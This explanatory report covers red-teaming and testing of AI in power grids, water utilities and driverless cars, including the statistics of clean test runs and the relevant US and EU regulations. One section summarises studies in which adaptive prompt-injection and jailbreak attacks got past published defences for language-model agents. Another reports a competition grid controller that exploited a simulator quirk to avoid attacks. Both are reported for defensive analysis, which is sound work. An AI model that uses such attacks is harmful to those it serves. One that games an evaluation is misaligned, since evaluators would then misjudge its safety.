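Retraining often helps, but it can also make forecasts worse. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) includes a test of eight forecasting set-ups on district heating, which pipes heat to buildings, over 2021–2024. The researchers retrained the models whenever a statistical test signalled drift. This cut one model's typical error from 30.03% to 19.31% and another's from 26.21% to 18.81%, but made two others worse. Years with more drift signals didn't consistently bring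 larger gains from retraining.

Retraining all the models took about three minutes. To check the result, a utility can run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks and keep whichever predicts better.

### Why most alarms can be false

A fault detector can be very accurate even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose the invented water utility uses one to check ten pumps every hour for about 14 months, or about 100,000 checks. The pump is faulty in 100 of those checks. The detector catches 99% of the faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of the checks on normal pumps.

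| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty hours | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Normal hours | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

share of alarms that are right = 99 ÷ (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

The detector is right in 99% of hours, but staff get two or three alarms a day, and about ten in every eleven are false. If staff get tired of this and investigate only every second alarm, they will find about 50 of the 100 faults.

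Catching more faults would hardly help. Even a detector that caught every fault would be right in only 9% of its alarms, because normal hours are so much more common than faulty ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to about 50%. Raising an alarm only when a second, independent detector with the same error rates agreed would raise it to 91%, but the system would miss two faults instead of one. The gain would be smaller if the same hot afternoon caused false alarms in both detectors.

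CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that operators compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. In their example, an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but they ask only that false alarms be "rare". A utility should set a number, such as one false alarm a week, because even a 1% false alarm rate can be far too high.

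### Lost skills and late answers

Staff who rely on a detector that is nearly always right may miss the hazards it misses, and they may forget how to run the plant without it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of both effects but don't measure how quickly skills fade. They suggest training staff to check the AI against other evidence, including vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. For example, a mechanic who hears a bearing grinding should stop the pump even if the screen shows no fault.

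An AI system can also give the right answer too late. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) reports decision times for a program that relieves overloaded power lines in a simulator. The program made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds. Both times are fast enough for a program that acts every five minutes, but far too slow for a protective relay, which has to act within a small fraction of a second.

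Human approval adds to the delay. If a program works in five-minute steps and an operator takes six minutes to approve an action, the next step has begun and the advice may be out of date. A test should therefore time the whole process, from the sensor reading to when the equipment moves, and record the slowest case as well as the average.

### One fault at many sites

Suppose 50 water utilities buy the same pump scheduler, and each gets a bad schedule on one day in 100. If those days are unrelated, a utility somewhere will get a bad schedule about every other day, but ten will practically never get one on the same day. If the cause is a faulty update sent to every utility at once, all 50 may fail together. Each utility has the same number of bad days either way, but when those days coincide, neighbours can't lend water tankers or engineers because they need their own, and the supplier's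 help desk gets 50 calls at once. Waymo's help desk had a similar surge in calls when a power cut stopped its robotaxis.

In this hypothetical example, the supplier could easily reduce the risk by sending each update to five utilities a week before the rest. That won't help if unusual weather causes errors in every copy of the model on the same day, so operators also need a second source of information besides the model.

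MISO runs the power grid across 15 US states and the Canadian province of Manitoba. *Operationalizing Uncertainty* (Campbell, 2026) describes software that checks the wind and solar forecasts MISO buys and switches to another supplier if a forecast is missing, unstable or poor. In some cases this has avoided an error of about 350 megawatts (MW) in the wind forecast. Two suppliers that rely on the same weather data could still be wrong at the same time.

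### From a wrong forecast to a power cut

Demand forecasts are usually good, but the energy expert Alison Silverstein told S&P Global that the misses are what matter, not the average error. PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, had an average error of 1.17% in its forecasts of hourly peaks in November 2025, according to RTO Insider's *load forecast error*. Two months later, during a winter storm, its errors were relatively high, although it overestimated demand, which is usually the safer mistake. EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, likewise warns in its *Load Forecasting Initiative* that forecasts which are accurate on average can struggle in extreme events.

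Imagine a grid operator whose model forecasts demand of 20,000 MW tomorrow evening. A second model rates the uncertainty as low, so the operator keeps 800 MW in reserve instead of the 1,600 MW it would hold on a high-risk day. The evening turns out colder than any in the training data, and demand reaches 21,000 MW. The reserve covers 800 MW of the extra 1,000 MW. Large power stations that are off need hours to start, and neighbouring grids have no power to spare because it is cold there too. The operator has to cut off customers in rotation to shed the remaining 200 MW, about 1% of demand.

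The operator ran short because the cold evening caused errors in both models. The forecasting error alone would not have caused the cut, because 1,600 MW of reserve would have covered it with 600 MW left over.

Each step has happened in practice, though not as a single documented chain:

- **The forecast is wrong.** During a heatwave on 22 May 2024, an older model at the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec expected demand to fall as usual. It didn't, and an operator had to step in, according to Verdict. The company had put newer neural networks into service the previous October, so this case isn't evidence against them.
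- **The risk rating is wrong.** MISO said its machine-learning risk predictor needed improvement after six missed calls in autumn 2025, according to RTO Insider's *MISO Usage, Outages Up in Fall 2025*.
- **The rating affects the reserve.** *Dynamic Reserve* (2026) explains that MISO uses machine learning to forecast the combined uncertainty from demand, renewables, generator failures and other causes, and sets its reserve requirements accordingly.
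- **The reserve runs short.** MISO had shortages on seven days in autumn 2025, one of them lasting 40 minutes, according to Milton (2026), in *IMM Quarterly Report*. A shortage can have many causes, such as a failed generator, so these may have nothing to do with the six missed calls.
- **Customers lose power.** Utilities in the south-eastern United States cut customers off in rotation during the storm of December 2022, when demand was higher than expected and many power stations failed in the cold.

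The link from a wrong AI rating to a power cut is hypothetical. MISO's record is also better than the six missed calls suggest. MISO's *Fall 2025 Operations Report* (2025) describes a mild season in which operations went as expected, and Campbell reports that the model performed well during Winter Storm Enzo, when it helped MISO get power stations ready in advance.

One of the improvements shows how using a model's output for the wrong part of the day can hide risk. In a February update for Missouri's regulator, MISO (2026) wrote that it needed to assess all 24 hours instead of planning around the peak hour. On 16 March, for example, the model rated uncertainty as medium in the peak hour but high in the nine hours before it. Under the new method, MISO treated the whole day as high-risk.

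### What the joint guidance recommends

The guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published on 3 December 2025 is the most detailed official advice on these failures. The NSA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also signed it. Compliance is voluntary. Operators first have to decide whether to use AI at all, and NSA (2025) summarises the guidance as advising them to add it only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

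The agencies recommend that operators who go ahead use staged testing like the pump scheduler's. They add that virtual controllers can speed up tests that don't depend on physical effects. Testing with a virtual controller may show that a command arrives in the wrong format, but not that a valve sticks.

Red teaming continues after the system goes into service. The agencies include it among the regular checks even for an AI system that only reads plant data and recommends maintenance. They don't set an interval, but a change to the equipment can cause drift, so it should prompt a new test, as a model update does.

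Operators should also decide in advance when to go back to non-AI control, for example if the model's accuracy falls below a set limit. The agencies leave the limits to each operator, which is reasonable because a tank that takes six hours to empty allows more error than a power line that overheats in minutes.

The agencies' advice on human approval depends on what the AI does. If it only makes recommendations, staff can handle them like any other proposed change to the plant. If it controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before anybody notices. The agencies therefore want operators to limit what the AI can control without human involvement, and to bring in a person when a reading crosses a safety limit or conflicts with another sensor's.

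The advice against letting language models make safety decisions is based on the models' unreliability. A language model can make up a plausible answer, and an operator in a hurry may act on it. A plant could still use one to summarise the night shift's notes, as long as a fixed alarm or a trained person decides when to close a valve.

### How learned controllers cope with disturbances

Researchers are testing AI that would run parts of a power grid instead of only giving advice. Many use Grid2Op, a simulator built by the French transmission operator RTE. According to *RL2Grid* (2025), the simulator models how much current each line can carry, how fast generators can change their output and how long a disconnected line must stay off. The AI controller learns by trial and error in the simulator.

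In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) forced line outages on a small simulated grid and measured the average number of steps, out of 200, that each controller survived over 20 runs. A line is overloaded when its loading is above 1.

| Controller | Steps survived | Average peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
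| Learned controller alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| With a safety filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| With a filter and a two-level design | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The filter simulates each action one step ahead and blocks it if a line would overload. It tripled the survival time, but lines still overloaded. One likely reason is that the filter replaces a blocked action with no action, which can also be dangerous after an outage. In the two-level design, the learned part chooses from a short list of simple actions, and the filter rarely had to block one. The test was small. On a larger grid, apparently without forced outages, the learned controller survived all 200 steps without a filter.

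Wrong readings are a different kind of disturbance. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) changed only the data a learned controller received from a simulated grid, not the grid itself. They used a 14-bus grid (a bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect) and ran 35 episodes of up to four weeks each. Random faults, such as missing measurements, mostly left survival time and overall performance above 90% of normal. However, the controller took many more actions to achieve this, which would wear out switches in a real grid.

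A second AI that had learned when and where to interfere cut the same measures to below 30%. It could also replace readings with zero or a huge number, so its advantage didn't come from timing alone. But random faults alone would not have revealed this weakness, just as random meter errors didn't reveal the pump scheduler's.

Another approach is to switch from the AI controller to a conventional optimisation program when the controller's predictions are uncertain. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, Zhang (2026) trained several versions of the part of the controller that predicts an action's results. If their predictions disagree too much, the conventional program takes over. Zhang tested this on a simulated local power network with 907 buses, using unusual days with demand surges, failing solar output and false readings. With a cautious setting,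 the conventional program took over in 75.8% of episodes, which removed 94.0% of the extra cost from broken grid limits in the most serious situations. With a looser setting, it took over in 61.5% of episodes, which removed 88.0% of that cost.

The conventional program was therefore in charge for most of the unusual episodes, so an operator would still have to maintain it. Zhang also compared the disagreement score with standard methods of spotting unfamiliar data. All of them recognised unusual days about equally well, but only the disagreement score was clearly related to how badly the controller then performed (a rank correlation of 0.61, against about −0.2 for the others). An alarm for unfamiliar conditions can therefore miss the cases where the controller performs worst.

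Learned controllers sometimes beat conventional ones. *PowerZooJax* (2026) tested both on a simulated network with tightened voltage limits. With no control, voltages broke the limits in 8.73 steps per episode. A conventional rule cut this by 32%, and two learned controllers cut it by 44%. A third learned controller, trained specifically to respect limits, cut it by only 9%.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered a program in a 2026 competition on a 118-bus grid with sudden line outages. The program, which compares possible actions by simulating them, got through the full week in 189 of 208 final tests. Adding learned parts to earlier versions didn't measurably improve the results.

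The program also exploited a quirk of the competition. The simulated attacker skipped a region if one of its target lines was already disconnected, so the program kept one line per region switched off. In the team's own 764 tests, the program faced 62 attacks and completed 706 tests with these lines off, compared with 2,378 attacks and 679 completed tests with them on. A storm could still hit a region with one line switched off, and the region would have one fewer line to fall back on.

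### Testing the backups

No set of tests will find every fault, so a plant needs other ways to limit the harm. These can fail too.

A failsafe may work as designed and still start too late. Suppose the failsafe at the invented water utility switches back to the old pumping rules when the tank falls to 1,500 cubic metres, 300 above the fire reserve. It passes a test at three in the morning. But for four hours every evening, the town uses 700 cubic metres an hour and the pumps can deliver only 500. If the failsafe starts at the beginning of that period, the tank still falls by 800 cubic metres to 700, well below the reserve of 1,200. Before the evening peak, the trigger level has to be at least 2,000. Testers should trigger the failsafe at the worst time of day, in a simulation first, and check that it doesn't use the same level sensor as the AI.

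Testers should check monitoring by planting faults in a copy of the system. They can cut off a sensor, freeze it at its last value and then make it drift by 1% a week, recording how long the staff take to notice each fault. The missing signal should be easy to spot and the slow drift much harder. For software like MISO's that switches between forecasts, testers should try a forecast that looks normal but is 10% too low, as well as one that never arrives.

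A utility can test whether operators catch the AI's mistakes by mixing wrong recommendations into a training simulator and counting how many they accept. If operators approve nearly everything within seconds, their approval adds delay but little safety. Showing them fewer recommendations, with the sensor readings behind each one, may help, and the utility can repeat the test to find out.

Staff need to practise running the pumps by hand in real conditions. The utility can switch the AI off without warning, with a second team standing by, and time how long the staff take to get the pumps running. If they took 90 minutes, that would be too slow for a busy evening with 2,000 cubic metres in the tank, when the water would fall to the fire reserve about 69 minutes after all the pumps stopped. The utility would have to keep more water in the tank or train its staff to respond faster.

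The drill should include people who joined after the plant adopted AI, since they may never have run the plant without it. If several utilities held the drill on the same day, they would also find out whether they all rely on the same supplier's engineers.

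## How much does a red-team result prove?

A single failure proves that a fault exists, at least in the conditions of the test. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program's developers fixed the problem after hearing about it. But a fault in one system may not matter in another. For example, most sticker attacks that fooled research models failed on commercial cars.

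A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The system may be sound, or the team may have run too few tests or the wrong ones.

### What a clean run of tests rules out

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

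(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. The invented pump scheduler had three clean results:

| Clean result | Limit by the rule of three | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff received a warning in 20 of 20 runs | 15% | 13.9% |
| The low-water switch protected the reserve in 50 of 50 runs | 6% | 5.8% |
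| Random meter errors did no harm in 10,000 simulated days | 0.03% | 0.03% |

After 50 clean runs, the switch could still fail about once in every 17 times the level sensor sticks. The 10,000 clean days are consistent with one failure about every 3,300 days, or nine years.

The trials have to resemble the conditions in which the system is used and differ from one another. Fifty runs of the same simulated evening with the same settings provide little more evidence than one run. The count has to restart after an update, because the earlier trials tested different software.

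### RAND's 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier, a developer would have to drive this far without a single death:

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

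Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the human fatality rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

A test with no deaths also requires the fewest miles. If the cars' death rate were close to that of human drivers, the developer would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If the cars were 20% less deadly than human drivers, the developer would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer.

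In 2016, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has now driven about 271 million without a human at the wheel. That mileage doesn't settle the question, because Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires zero deaths and a car that stays the same, and Waymo has changed its software many times during those miles. They concluded that developers would need simulation and other methods as well as road tests.

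### How simulation reduces the number

Most miles in a realistic simulation are as uneventful as real ones. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then corrects the result. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, estimate the crash rate as:

crash rate ≈ average over all tests of [ W(x) × chance of a crash in x ], where W(x) = P(x) ÷ q(x)

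- x is one test, including everything the other drivers do in it.
- P(x) is the probability of that test in real traffic.
- q(x) is its probability in the simulator.
- W(x) is the weight that corrects for the difference.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one real trip in 10,000, and the simulator includes one in every 10 trips. A crash after a cut-in then counts as a thousandth of a crash. In 1,000 simulated trips, the car meets 100 cut-ins and crashes 20 times. The estimated crash rate is 20 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000, or 2 crashes per 100,000 trips. At the real cut-in rate, testers would need about a million trips to see 20 crashes.

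Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, tried this with two simulated cars on a highway. They changed less than 2% of the nearby drivers' manoeuvres to ones that real drivers make and that were likely to cause a crash. To reach the same precision, one car needed about 1/500 as many tests as in natural traffic, and the other about 1/6,000.

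The method depends on knowing how often each event happens on real roads. If cut-ins actually happen on one trip in 5,000, the true crash rate in the example is twice the estimate, and more simulation won't reveal the mistake. Feng and colleagues built their traffic from recordings of highway driving in daylight on dry roads, so their crash rates don't apply to driving in town on a wet night. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) warns that existing simulations of dangerous traffic can misrepresent how people behave, how vehicles move and which kinds of crash are common. An event that nobody put into the simulator, such as the flooded road behind one of Waymo's recalls, isn't counted in the estimate.

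One check on a simulation is to compare its human drivers' crash rate with the real one. In the Michigan simulation, the rate was 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the state's records. The match is reassuring but partly by design, because the method adjusts how often simulated drivers make mistakes until their crashes resemble real ones.

Autoware.Universe had 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles in the same simulation, about 1,000 times the human rate. It would crash about every 330 miles even in natural traffic. Importance sampling is far more useful for a car that drives about as well as a person, because such a car rarely crashes.

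Liu and colleagues also tested 14 separate driving skills, of which Autoware.Universe passed six. For example, it avoided a collision in all 36 cut-in cases. By the rule of three, it could still fail in about 8% of cases chosen the same way. The researchers set a 95% confidence level for the whole skill, but this assumes that a car that passes one case will also pass those close to it. Adversarial examples show that this assumption is risky for AI.

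### Why the rule fails against an attacker

The rule of three puts an upper bound on a system's average failure rate over cases like those in the test, but an attacker looks for the worst case and then uses it every time.

Suppose one in ten million patterns of altered meter readings would drain the invented utility's tank. Ten thousand random tests have about one chance in 1,000 of including such a pattern. They will almost certainly find nothing, and the resulting limit of 0.03% will be correct for random errors. But an attacker who works out such a pattern can succeed on the first day. The optimised attacks on the pump scheduler exposed a milder form of the same weakness.

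A fixed list of attacks has a similar problem. If a defence stops all 300 attacks drawn from a public collection, it probably stops at least 99% of that collection. But an attacker can also read the collection and try an attack that isn't in it.

### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

Researchers have known for years that this happens. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) recounts how Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples by aiming each attack at what the method measured. Athalye and colleagues later found that seven of nine defences from a single conference only appeared robust, and Tramèr and colleagues then broke thirteen more.

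Developers of language models have also overestimated their defences by testing them against fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model to break its own rules). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but most of the rates rose above 90% when the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence. Two of the defences, which try to keep the model's attention on the user's request, let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but over 95% when a program could revise its attempts. In an online contest, more than 500 people together succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

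Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. A utility cares about both, because an attacker who needs thousands of attempts is more likely to set off an alarm than one who needs three.

Other retests had similar results. In 2025, Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight of the prompt-injection defences they tried, with success rates above 50%, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested 21 set-ups in which a defence protected an AI agent using a website. Attackers who knew how each defence worked and could try up to ten versions of a page succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

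That average overstates how much adapting mattered. In 16 of the 21 set-ups, fixed attacks succeeded at least 87% of the time, roughly as often as with no defence. Adapting mattered most against the few defences that had seemed to work. Against SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious screenshots, fixed attacks on one type of agent succeeded 15.9% of the time and adapted attacks 80.6%.

Defences against physical attacks did somewhat better. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 ways of protecting a detector from adversarial patches. Adaptive attacks got past many of them, but a few held up fairly well. One of the most robust, PAD, took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car.

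The way researchers score a defence can also mislead them, even if the attack is strong enough. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a case where the same defence against the same attack showed a clear benefit in three of four comparisons or in none, depending on which text the defence received during scoring.

The most promising exceptions check each action against a rule outside the model, like the approval record that protected network settings, rather than trying to recognise an attack. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), no adaptive attacker could get an action authorised, even with full inside information. The test used only 30 scenarios, so by the rule of three the failure rate could still be 10%. But the researchers also checked the guarantee in every possible case of their formal model, which is much stronger evidence than 30 clean trials. It remains unclear how well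 this kind of defence works more widely. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) still described its resistance to strong, optimised attacks as an open question.

### How much risk is left after repairs

Finding a fault doesn't make anybody safer until someone repairs it. If tests find 80% of the risk and repairs remove 90% of what the tests find, then

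risk left = 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%

If the developers file the report and repair nothing, 100% is left, however good the testing was.

The 80% is a share of the risk, not of the number of faults. A team might find eight faults out of ten, but if the two it missed account for half the risk, equally effective repairs would leave 55% of it. The calculation also suits accidents better than attacks. Fixing one fault doesn't make a stuck sensor more common, but an attacker who finds one route closed will look for another, so the remaining 28% may grow.

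Repairs can also do damage of their own. Zhang and colleagues retrained one detector on the attacks that had got past it and measured the results on two types of agent:

| | Browser agent, before | Browser agent, after | Computer agent, before | Computer agent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 87.0% | 0% | 91.5% | 0% |
| False alarms on harmless pop-ups | 1.1% | 76.7% | 1.1% | 38.9% |

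The retrained detector reduced the attack success rate to 0%, but it also flagged three in four harmless pop-ups, which would soon annoy users enough to switch it off. The 0% also covers only the original attacks, not those of an attacker who adapts to the retrained detector.

Zheng and colleagues got better but uneven results from retraining. They retrained three patch defences on a large collection of patches, then tested them on two kinds that the collection had left out. Against one of the new kinds, retraining raised the detector's score for finding people from 4 to 71 out of 100 with a defence called SAC, but only from 18 to 22 with another, Adyolo. So a repair that works on the attacks a red team found may do little against a new one.

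### Estimating the faults that nobody found

A red team knows how many faults it found but not how many there were, so it can't calculate the 80% in the example above. A second team can help. Suppose team A finds 20 faults, team B independently finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team A found 10 of team B's 15 faults, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all faults, then its 20 findings suggest a total of 30:

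total ≈ 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

If two red teams test the same system independently, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many faults both missed. Say one team finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25 different faults (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain that neither found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

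The estimate assumes that the teams work independently on the same version of the system and agree on what counts as the same fault. It also assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose the 10 shared faults are so obvious that any team would find them. Those 10 are then no evidence of how many harder faults exist. Team A found 10 of the harder faults and team B found 5, with none in common. If there were 50 hard faults, two teams with those counts would have no overlap about 31% of the time, so the true total, including the 10 obvious faults, could easily be 60. If there were only 20 hard faults, they would have no overlap less than 2% of the time.

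Teams with different specialities cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. The invented utility's penetration testers and model testers had no findings in common, so the formula would give an infinite number of faults. The method works best with two similar teams, but even then the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because most teams find the easy faults first.

### The dispute over red teaming

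Critics doubt that much of what people call red teaming really is red teaming. Majumdar and colleagues point out that the field hasn't agreed on the scope of AI red teaming, its structure or how to judge the results. One team may spend a month testing a whole plant while another spends an afternoon testing a chatbot, and both companies can say they have red-teamed their AI.

Majumdar and colleagues also think that most teams start too late. They want teams to start when somebody first proposes a system, and to ask questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all. A team that tests only the finished model can suggest a better filter, but by then the company has usually spent too much to accept that a float switch would have worked. The critics' other main complaints are that teams neglect the system around the model and that testing is only for show if nobody fixes the problems it finds.

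Spring and Bawa reply that AI red teaming belongs within established software testing. They argue that AI's unpredictability doesn't change that, because no general method can prove in advance how even a conventional program will behave, a result in computer science called Rice's theorem.

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt cybersecurity's practices, including its set procedure for reporting flaws to developers. They acknowledge the opposing view that AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own reporting centres and its own rewards for people who find flaws. On that view, cybersecurity's rules could hold back a fast-changing field. They answer that attackers ignore the distinction between AI and other software and target whichever part is weakest.

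The defenders have a good answer to the complaint about vague definitions, provided companies adopt the older practices. They also agree with the critics that teams should test whole systems. But an established process doesn't protect anyone if the people in charge leave out the dangerous part, as the Therac-25's maker did with software errors.

An outsider can often judge from the report whether a test was for show. A report on a serious test gives the threat model, the number of attempts, whether the attackers could adapt to the defences, and the results after repair. If a company says only that experts tested its system, readers can't apply even the rule of three, because they don't know the number of attempts.

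### Harm before and after red teaming

The repair studies compare how vulnerable a system was before and after a change, but they don't show whether anyone was safer as a result. No public study appears to compare accidents or successful attacks at infrastructure sites before and after red teaming, or between sites that do it and sites that don't. Waymo's recalls allow a count of incidents before and after a repair, but those faults were discovered on the road, not in a red-team test.

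A study of whether red teaming prevents serious incidents would have to be very large, because such incidents are rare. Suppose a plant that doesn't red-team its AI has one serious incident every 100 years, and red teaming cuts that to one every 200. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 4,700 years of operation in each group, or 940 plants per group for five years. They would also have to account for other differences between the groups, because operators that pay for red teaming probably take more care in other ways.

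Counting near misses would be much quicker than counting accidents. Suppose the low-water switch overrides the pump scheduler ten times a year at each plant without red teaming and five times a year at each plant with it. Comparing five plants from each group could then reveal the difference within a year, if the plants were otherwise alike. Researchers would still have to check whether plants with fewer near misses also have fewer accidents, but utilities could start counting now.

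## Which laws and official rules call for this testing?

As of December 2026, no US federal law specifically requires the operator of a power station or a water system to red-team its AI. A European Union (EU) law will require tests of some infrastructure AI from December 2027. The compulsory rules already in force mostly cover vehicles, medical devices and the companies that build the most capable models.

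### What lapsed in the United States

President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended its testing and reporting requirements for AI developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. The revocation also ended the yearly sector assessments, in the month the second round was due.

According to GAO, Homeland Security's delayed guidance for such assessments depends on a national security memorandum on infrastructure. A March 2025 executive order put that memorandum on hold for review, and agencies will need more time to plan after the review ends. Biden's order no longer sets a deadline for new assessments.

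America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 still requires a water system that serves more than 3,300 people to assess its risks every five years, including those to its computers and automated systems. The invented water utility could probably comply without ever running a test attack on its pump scheduler.

### What the June 2026 order offers

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns models that are good at hacking, not models that run equipment. Under the order, the director of the NSA uses a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. News reports often count the 30 days back from the public release, which may come later.

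Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump was due to sign one draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order says its model-access provisions cannot be used to create a compulsory licence.

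The administration finished the detailed framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration had not published it by 10 September, and The Information reports that it was still refusing to release information in November. Semafor's *View* mentions a Politico report that the checks would cover only the best models from US developers. The checks would therefore miss the foreign open-weight models that an attacker can download.

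It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is, as Hess pointed out in July in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026). On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. A developer that is free to refuse a test may still agree to it for fear of losing the right to sell its model.

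The order adds no duties for infrastructure operators. It tells CISA to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to get for organisations such as rural hospitals and local utilities. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, doubts that access alone will make these organisations safer, because many have small budgets and few security staff. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Kraprayoon calls for tools that fit each organisation's work and for technical staff to help install them.

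The order also set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. Its members use AI to find flaws in infrastructure software, confirm them and coordinate repairs. Joining is voluntary, and the program seems to focus on banks at first, according to Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The invented utility might get a faster patch for its controllers, but it would not find out how its scheduler handles a stuck level sensor.

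### NIST's unfinished profile

NIST is writing guidance that would apply to failures like the stuck sensor. In April 2026 it announced a profile for AI in critical infrastructure, which adapts its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) says the profile will cover resistance to attack, rigorous testing, fail-safe operation and systems that lose performance gradually instead of suddenly. The profile is meant to help operators tell suppliers what they need. For example, a utility could use it to write a contract that requires the scheduler to keep the fire reserve intact when a sensor fails.

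So far NIST has published only the two-page concept note, and it is also revising the parent framework, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. A separate profile on AI and cybersecurity reached a preliminary draft in December 2025, as Betancourt (2026), in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*, explains. It is voluntary for most organisations too. In the autumn of 2026, NIST also asked for comments on a draft method for evaluating AI systems. (Since an executive order of 29 September, the agency has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so later drafts may have unfamiliar titles.)

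Until NIST finishes the profile, US operators can use the joint guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners.

### When infrastructure AI is high-risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which can include infrastructure AI that is a safety component. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, AI is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger any of these. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that a system can meet the second condition even if nobody intended it for safety.

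The European Commission proposed a narrower reading in draft guidelines in May 2026. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm to count as high-risk. It must also serve digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and the government must have designated its operator as critical. The same program can therefore be high-risk at a large utility but not at a small one that hasn't been designated.

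An AI pressure sensor in a water network would be high-risk, as would a program that looks for anomalies in a power grid to keep it stable. A program that predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance would not be high-risk, provided independent safety systems keep working.

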